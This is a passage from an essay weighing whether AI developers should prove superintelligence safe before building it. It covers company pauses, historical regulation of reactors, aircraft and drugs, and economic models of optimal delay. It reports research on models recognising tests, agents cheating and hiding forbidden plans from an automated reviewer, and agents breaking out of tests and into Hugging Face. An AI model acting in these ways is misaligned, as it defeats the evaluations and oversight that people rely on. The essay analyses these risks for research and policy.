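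Anthropic had meanwhile postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and said it might wait longer. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic delayed the run even though it had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. But the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that the company had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

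Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period, with an exemption for safety and security research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a reactor's control rod. Delayed neutrons would be a closer comparison, because a waiting period lengthens each generation without changing *k*, the growth from one generation to the next, which a control rod lowers. If a company needs 120 days to build a better model from its current one, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 134 days. A 90-day wait stretches it to 210 days, which reduces the company's output from three generations a year to 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait. And if one generation were so much more capable than the last that people could not control it, three extra months to study it might not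 help.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, makes the precondition claim about the extreme form of this process, in which AI improves itself with no human involvement. It says nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's second essay, goes further and proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a limit. Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it were far beyond what they can understand.

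OpenAI suggests locating the limits with a combination of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next words of a text, and other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's private code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

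Critics doubt that the companies' plans would restrain anyone. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, expects that a company could satisfy a legal demand for risk reports without taking the exercise seriously, and that audits would achieve little unless someone could act on them. He says the companies have let evaluators in but given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic concludes that it can't build AI safely, but doesn't explain how the company would find that out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has the opposite worry, according to Freedom Bunker. He fears that officials with the power to shut down AI would themselves be hard to control, and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules.

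The table compares the main measures. The last row is a proposal.

| Measure | Stage | Standard of proof | Who judges | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Training and release | Safeguards adequate for the model's level | Anthropic | Only by its own promise, which it dropped |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Release at High, development as well at Critical | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | OpenAI | By its own policy |
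| Executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days before release | None | Government tests, developer decides | No |
| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | Continuing a reinforcement learning run | A safety case, as an aspiration | Senior managers, each with a veto | By its own policy, still in draft |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No particular stage | None | Outside auditor and board committee | No |
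| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Using a new model to improve the next | None, only the passage of time | Anthropic | By its own policy, as a trial |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Training, internal use and release | No unacceptable risk, and safeguards that match capability | Government agency, with approved auditors | It would if Congress passed it |

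## What the historical cases share and where superintelligence differs

Amodei's proposed law would make AI companies show that a model is safe enough before they train it, use it internally or release it. Few of the technologies people compare with AI faced a safety requirement that early in their development.

| Case | Which came first | Stage at which people required proof | What prompted the rule | Worst single failure |
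|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor and first bomb | Safety, as the builders judged it | First operation | The physicists' own worries | None in the first trials, but the Castle Bravo test of 1954 had triple the predicted yield |
| Nuclear power plants | Licensing came before use, and numerical risk limits almost 30 years after | Building and first operation | Foresight for licensing, Three Mile Island for the limits | Chernobyl, 4,000 deaths by Russell's figure |
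| Aircraft | Use, by more than 20 years in the United States | Carrying passengers | Frequent crashes, and companies that wanted standards | Tenerife, 583 deaths |
| Medicines | Use, by thousands of years | Sale, and later trials on people | Elixir Sulfanilamide, then thalidomide | Vioxx, an estimated 88,000–140,000 cases of serious heart disease |
| Recombinant DNA | Safety | The experiment itself | The scientists' own worries | No accident known to have harmed the public |

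Safety came first where experts could describe a disaster before one happened, and where it might have harmed people outside the work. Aircraft and medicines mostly harmed their users, a few at a time, and governments acted after enough of them had died. These two cases count against the precondition claim as a description of what societies do, but they don't show that proving safety beforehand is impossible, because companies learned to meet the rules once they had to.

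The other three cases give the claim only limited support. Fermi's team and the recombinant DNA researchers largely judged their own work. Regulators licensed reactors for years before they could calculate the risk of a meltdown, and biologists got most of their evidence after their pause ended. Only the bomb's designers had to assess a danger by calculation alone, and they had to answer the narrow question of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

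Conditions that scientists set for themselves can also fail. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, describes how scientists quickly called for a moratorium on inheritable changes to human embryos after the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 made it possible to alter them. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. He went to prison, but when scientists again called for a global moratorium, many of their leading colleagues opposed it.

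Where requiring proof of safety in advance worked, it did so partly because of the technology being regulated. Carpenter and Ezell's conditions for drug regulation mostly concern regulators and firms, but five other conditions concern the technology itself. People understood how it could fail, small trials predicted how it would behave at full scale, and it did not react to being tested. Its failures left survivors who could learn from them, and researchers could work on safety without first creating the danger. No historical case met all five perfectly, but strength in one could make up for weakness in another.

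### Knowing how failures happen

LA-602 gave equations for the failure that physicists feared, but AI developers have no such equations for the failure they fear. They can inspect all of a model's weights but can't read its goals from them. Interpretability researchers are trying to change this by working out what the numbers inside a model represent.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gives some idea of how far this work has got. The researchers examined whether six openly available models, with 7 to 49 billion weights, internally distinguish a test from real use. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator.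 They subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over the pairs, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction.

The usual measure of such a score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Every model's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer but below 0.5 at several others. The researchers also pushed the activations of four models towards the test side while the models wrote, which made them mention being tested more often. Stronger pushes made one model return empty answers.

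Researchers can find a trace of one idea inside a model and use it to influence what the model writes. But a detector with an AUROC of 0.7 ranks three in ten pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, so the score may partly reflect those differences. This evidence falls far short of the understanding that let physicists put an upper limit on a reaction.

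*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* replies that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for alignment. People already hold corporations and large computer programs to specifications, laws and contracts without fully understanding them. The author expects the inner workings of AI models to be messy, so any explanation simple enough to follow would be wrong in some cases. He would use interpretability mainly for diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods produces more deception.

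The history of medicine supports him. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and the FDA approves drugs based on trials even if nobody can explain the results. But a developer who doesn't understand the mechanism depends heavily on trials, which must predict what will happen in use.

### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that trials of AI will not show whether safety methods work when it matters most. At some point, they say, developers will build the first AI system that could take power from humanity if it tried. All earlier tests will have been on systems that could not, so those tests will only show how AI behaves when a takeover would fail. Safety methods have to work on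 the first system that could succeed, because nobody will get a second attempt if the methods fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't go and repair it after launch. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software worked in pounds of force and another's expected metric units.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute make a related argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They point out that scientists are often wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Physics progressed anyway because later experiments exposed such mistakes. Alignment researchers lack a safe way to discover their mistakes. If they are too optimistic about a system,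 the developer may release it before anyone finds the error.

The main reply is that capability grows gradually. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* predicts that human-level AI will not arrive at a single moment, and that people may recognise it only in retrospect, as they do recessions. If so, developers could test their methods on a long series of systems, each much like the last. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which researchers first confirm that one AI agent is not scheming, then use it to help check a slightly better agent, which helps check the next. The plan's supporters hope that each agent will be good enough to do the research its successor requires, as long as the differences between agents stay small.

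But a gradual process can cross a threshold. Chicago Pile-1 grew one layer at a time, and its behaviour changed completely when *k* passed 1. Fermi could tell from nightly readings how close the pile was to that point, but AI developers have no way to measure how close a model is to being able to take over.

Gradual progress therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it improves the odds if weak models show the tendencies that would be dangerous in strong ones, as defenders of iterative deployment expect. The incidents of 2026 fit this expectation, since agents broke out of their tests and people stopped them.

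### Tests that a model can recognise

Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI models could sometimes recognise a test, and other researchers have since measured how well they do it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews the measurements from 2025. In one study, nine frontier models tried to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Other researchers looked at how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of one set of tests for scheming, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

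Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user seemed to need the answer for a real task. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2025 study, which used different transcripts.

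In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues also showed six models records of real coding sessions, and on average the models mistook them for tests about half the time. A model that is often unsure may behave well in real use in case someone is testing it. But this is not very reassuring if the model recognises tests much better than it recognises real work.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1% of the sessions it classifies as real, and never in the others. If it classifies half of real sessions as real but only 1% of tests, it breaks the rules in 0.5% of real sessions and 0.01% of tests. A developer who runs 3,000 tests then has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. With no failures, the developer would conclude by the 3/*n* rule that the failure rate is below 0.1%, though the rate in real sessions is five times that.

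Reading a model's answers may not reveal that it recognizes a test. When Heidari and colleagues gave six models questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected one. How test-like a prompt looked in a model's activations barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, though imprecise measurement may explain part of the mismatch. Developers also don't have to teach models to distinguish tests from other prompts. In the one model family whose training stages the researchers could compare, the distinction was already present after the first stage, and later training sharpened it.

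This problem has already led an outside evaluator to decline to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, according to a 2026 Anthropic document cited by Heidari and colleagues. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not trust the results.

The best reply is that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on their suspicions. They asked each model outright, so they regard their results as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. But they also cite several experiments in which researchers suppressed or strengthened a model's internal signal that it was being tested, and this changed how those models behaved on safety tests.

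Regulators have previously dealt with a product that recognised tests. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly build tests from real conversations and keep monitoring a model in use. Some of the evidence then arrives only after the model is in use, which is a problem for anyone who wants proof before it runs. Even a failed test can mislead, because a model may break a rule after noticing that the situation is staged and nobody can get hurt.

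### Failures that leave survivors

The worst failures in the table harmed up to roughly 100,000 people and left governments, investigators and most of the industry intact. Regulators drew on such failures to set later standards of proof, including the one-in-a-billion rule for airliners. Nobody could learn from an irreversible failure of superintelligence, so proving safety beforehand matters more than it did for aircraft. It is also harder, because there can be no record of full-scale failures to work from.

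Copying makes the problem worse. When a cracked window frame destroys one aircraft, others of the same design may fly for months before their frames crack. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably affect the others at the same time.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence. Its example is Kim Jong Un, whom it calls probably one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. Kim has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, and the world has so far survived him. The paper also argues that detecting misuse matters more than preventing it, because someone who wants a forbidden answer from a model has to get past its refusals only once but has to escape detection every time. It therefore proposes reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety research and monitoring.

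Kim is a weak comparison in one respect, because other people can contain him. He can't copy himself, he depends on others to carry out his orders, and far stronger countries can deter him. To contain an unaligned superintelligence in the same way, people would need other AI systems that were both strong enough to oppose it and trustworthy, and building those systems would require solving much of the alignment problem.

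The bomb's designers might not have survived the failure they feared either, but they understood the physics well enough to rule it out. The biologists of 1975 relied on containment they could test, but containment is harder to test for a model that may try to escape.

### Safety research without the dangerous system

Roy Curtiss built and tested his weakened bacteria before anyone had put a dangerous gene in them. A pause is more useful if alignment researchers can likewise build and test safeguards before anyone has built a superintelligence, though Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too simple for researchers to learn much from them.

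*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which existing AI systems did some of the research. The experiments covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to trick a model into harmful answers. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model of 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results.

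The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance a method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined scores from several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth scored zero. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

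For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then paid 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the faults. For each of these, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

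Another of their experiments is more relevant to a pause. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 approaches. The best used around 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This suggests that a weaker system can help align a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, the difference in capability was small, and the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

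Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to hide a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the cheating affected the reported results. The researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

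Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on tasks like these will carry over to the hardest parts of alignment. An agent can improve a benchmark score because each attempt gets a clear result. No benchmark measures whether a superintelligence is safe, so someone has to judge that from many indirect tests. People are bad at such judgements, and training an AI on human approval may teach it to produce research that looks right to reviewers. The remaining mistakes will then tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some may also be unlike human mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

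They worry most about how to combine evidence. If five independent tests each miss a dangerous model one time in five, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if there is a 2% chance that all five depend on the same mistaken assumption, they will miss it together at least once in 50. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions, so a thousand papers by copies of one model may be much weaker evidence than they appear.

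*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* adds a practical objection to relying on an "AI scientist". It predicts that companies will already have deployed powerful agents throughout the economy by the time such a system exists, leaving no time to use it for safety first. It also argues that safety, like computer security, takes years of building and adopting protective systems. Experts knew in 1996 that MD5, a method of checking that files are genuine, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020. However, the prediction that there will be no time is about companies in a race, and an enforced pause would be one way to create that time.

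Researchers can evidently reduce known, measurable faults without a superintelligence, and can do so faster with today's models than with those of 2023. It is much less certain that this will prepare them for faults that first appear in stronger systems. Chen and colleagues list such unknown faults among the ways their approach could fail, because agents can't reduce a fault that has no score for them to improve.

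### Nielsen's objection

Even a superintelligence that met all these tests might not be safe. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power such a system confers, whoever controls it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. An aligned system might refuse. But armies, open-source groups and rival companies would draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places, and some would build systems that would help. Removing a system's protections can also be cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

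The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that there may be a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to destroy civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one, but Nielsen argues that if one exists, a superintelligence could discover it much sooner than humans would, and make it available to many more people.

Nielsen thinks alignment research may increase the danger. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product. That success helped start the race to build more powerful systems.

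Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies adapt. They can screen orders for synthetic DNA, control laboratory equipment and use AI to strengthen their defences. This approach has worked for thousands of inventions, and he expects it to keep working for a while. He doubts that it will work if capabilities jump, because even experts can misjudge what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

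Nielsen's argument applies to anything that speeds up science, so its force depends on how far AI-driven discovery outpaces institutions' ability to respond. But it exposes a gap in any rule that examines one system at a time. A developer can write a safety case for its own model, but not for a rival's copy with the protections removed. Reactor licensing has a similar gap. The NRC can be satisfied that a power plant will not melt down, but this does nothing to stop another country from using reactor technology to make a bomb. Governments rely on separate inspections and controls on nuclear material to prevent that. A safety condition for superintelligence would likewise have to cover the world's ability to withstand what other people might do with similar systems. Nielsen answers "I wish I knew" to his own question about what should be done instead of concentrating on alignment.

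### What analogies can establish

Hatz found that writers on AI use nuclear history in three ways that don't require the technologies to be very similar. Some borrow concepts, as in a proposal that adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because the others could attack its AI infrastructure. Some look for mistakes to avoid in cases such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 United States proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Others use history to show that a radical idea once had serious support, as when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to support international control.

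The five cases in the table are useful mainly as counterexamples to general rules. The pause of 1974 shows that scientists sometimes hold back before an accident, and aviation shows that societies don't always demand proof first. But five cases are too few to estimate how likely a new technology is to follow either pattern. As Hatz points out, nuclear history happened only once, and nobody can rerun it with different decisions.

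The sample also has a bias that better research could not remove. People survived all five technologies, but if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it. The record would therefore look reassuring even if technologies that deadly were possible.

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by how dangerous each one was, how much it cost to develop and whether governments could control its physical parts. He concludes that international controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI if it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track. If it is dangerous but widely accessible, genetic engineering may be a better guide.

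He is most wary of repeating the American restrictions on exports of strong encryption. They probably slowed its spread, but determined users got it anyway and American software companies lost business to foreign rivals. The deliberately weakened versions that companies were allowed to export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Frontier AI currently looks more like nuclear technology because it is expensive to train, but encryption would become the closer comparison if dangerous models became cheap.

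## What waiting costs and who has reason to wait

Patients died while regulators reviewed good drugs, and coal plants went on polluting while utilities cancelled reactors. Delaying a safe superintelligence would also do harm, since people would go without whatever benefits it could have provided. An example with invented numbers shows when a delay is worth that harm.

Suppose that a catastrophe is worth 0, a successful launch today is worth 1, and success loses 1% of its value for each year of delay. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe at launch, launching after *t* years has an expected payoff of

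(1 − *p*) × 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>

Let *p* start at 20%, and suppose safety research cuts it by a fifth each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 80% to 84%, a gain of 5%, while the delay loses 1%. After seven years most of the risk has gone, and an eighth year would add only 0.9%, which is less than the delay would lose. The best wait is therefore seven years, which raises the payoff from 0.80 to 0.893. But if research cuts the risk by only 2% a year, the first year raises the chance of success from 80% to 80.4%. That gain of 0.5% is less than the 1% lost to delay, and later years gain even less, so it is best not to wait.

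The starting risk is the same in both cases, so the best length of wait depends on how fast research reduces that risk. It also depends on how much is lost with each year of delay. Someone who cares about all future generations might say that a year's delay loses only a millionth of a future that could last a million years. The best wait would then be 48 years with the faster research and about 410 years with the slower. The published models differ widely on these two numbers, and some include only one.

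### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones leaves out safety progress and asks how much risk faster growth would justify. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times their average annual consumption. Another year of AI is worth having because it costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and gains 10%. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

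How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), they should continue for 40 years, ending up 55 times richer but running a one in three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, as it does in many economic models, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, they should not start under either assumption, because the first year's loss (12%) would exceed its gain (10%).

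Jones also considers a one-time risk taken when people first adopt the technology. In his standard case, where wellbeing has a ceiling, 10% growth justifies a risk of at most 4.9%, and even infinite consumption would justify only 7.1%. Medical gains would justify a much larger risk than wealth alone. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%. This is because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and they can directly offset the years that people stand to lose.

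Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. After a correction to the code in August 2025, the results showed that a pause was best in some cases.

More money might also speed up safety research and so shorten the wait. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, considers how large the budget should be. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person.

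### Learning before adopting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their main example, the new technology starts out as good as the old one but improves faster. It has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. The damage in each affected sector would be between one and five times that sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back.

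Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one. By Bayes' rule, it falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and to about 3% after 40. The best plan is for the least dangerous sectors to adopt the technology first and for the others to follow as the estimated risk falls. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60 years.

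Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that a more powerful technology does proportionally more damage when it goes wrong. A technology that keeps improving quickly also has most of its value in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. The result holds only where the damage would exceed the benefit. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

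Two assumptions make the wait so long. The first is that sectors cannot always switch back after adopting the technology. If they all could, each should adopt it as soon as it was better than the old one. The second is that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few of them use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) assumes instead that people learn about harms by using AI, and he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds that faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner, especially if people can still reverse the adoption.

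This is the economic form of the dispute between the precondition claim and LeCun's turbojet argument. Neither way of learning looks promising for superintelligence. Ten years in which nobody runs such a system would provide no evidence about what it would do, and running one to find out could be irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman's result supports waiting only if people can learn something relevant in the meantime, for instance from weaker models.

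### Growing through the dangerous period

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell, that faster growth could make humanity safer. In their model, the yearly risk of extinction rises with the level of technology and falls with spending on protection. Poorer people prefer to spend on consumption, but as they get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on protection. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Faster growth may raise the yearly risk for a while, but it also shortens the dangerous period. If that period carried a risk of 0.2% a year, for example, the total risk would be 18% over a century but about 10% over half a century.

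This reasoning works when the danger comes from each year spent at a certain level of technology, as with nuclear arsenals, but it is much weaker when the danger comes from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Reaching that step sooner doesn't shorten it and leaves less time to prepare. Aschenbrenner and Trammell are also writing about growth across the whole economy, including protective technology. Speeding up AI alone could bring the danger forward without the wealth and safety research that would reduce it.

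In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares the danger of building a superintelligence with the danger of waiting. While people wait, they remain exposed to wars, pandemics and everything else it might have prevented. In the model, they should stop waiting when another year of safety research would improve their odds of survival by less than those dangers would reduce them. This is the same rule as in the opening example, except that the harm from delay is the risk of extinction from other causes. Binder was surprised by how easily the rule could justify accepting a risk of a few percent.

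### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching when

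(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People can also launch later, when the risk is lower. Waiting then costs about 2.5% a year, because one person in 40 dies. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

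where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the death rates before and after launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the best wait is zero. The formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 80% |
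|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 19.7 years |
| 5% | None | 18.0 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

In the opening example, a starting risk of 20% that falls by a fifth each year justified a seven-year wait. Here it justifies a wait of 3.2 years, because each year of delay does more harm. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research reduces it fairly slowly.

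Bostrom then drops the assumption that research progresses at a constant rate. He expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Basing the launch date on test results works better than fixing it in advance. But the tests he imagines can only tell a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, and could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

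Such a pause would come after someone had built the system, so it would violate the Statement on Superintelligence. The pause also requires the system to be safe to study. If the system could escape or manipulate its testers, the most productive period for safety research would also be very dangerous.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk again starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 60 years left should want to wait about five years, while someone with eight years left should want to launch at once. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. Jones also finds that poorer people have more reason to gamble, because they gain more from extra consumption.

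But Bostrom's result depends most on leaving out people who do not yet exist. He showed in 2003 that, for someone who counts future generations, very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to include that perspective but left it out for length. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for rushing ahead and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

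Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. A premature one might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work could move to military projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban on training, so progress would be explosive when the ban ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading developer slowing down until its rivals catch up, but he thinks any lead is currently only a few months.

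### Does unsafe technology go unused?

These models mostly describe what is best for everyone, but companies act in their own interest. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a firm adopts a dangerous technology too early if it bears only part of the damage. Firms may also adopt it across sectors in the wrong order, since a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. A tax equal to the expected damage that each firm ignores would correct this, though regulators would have to know a great deal to set it. A simpler rule would bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk was low enough.

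On the descriptive reading of "safety comes first", much of this intervention is unnecessary because nobody can profit from an unsafe technology for long. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are most serious. They think companies have a commercial reason to control AI because a poorly controlled system would make too many errors to be useful. They still want regulation where the harm falls on others.

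Self-driving cars fit this account well. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week by the spring of 2025. Its own researchers reported far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The careless companies lost the market, though partly because regulators intervened.

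AI sales suggest that companies have little commercial reason to wait until their models are safe. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Its customers were paying for models that still made up facts and could follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. In 2026 OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers less than two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

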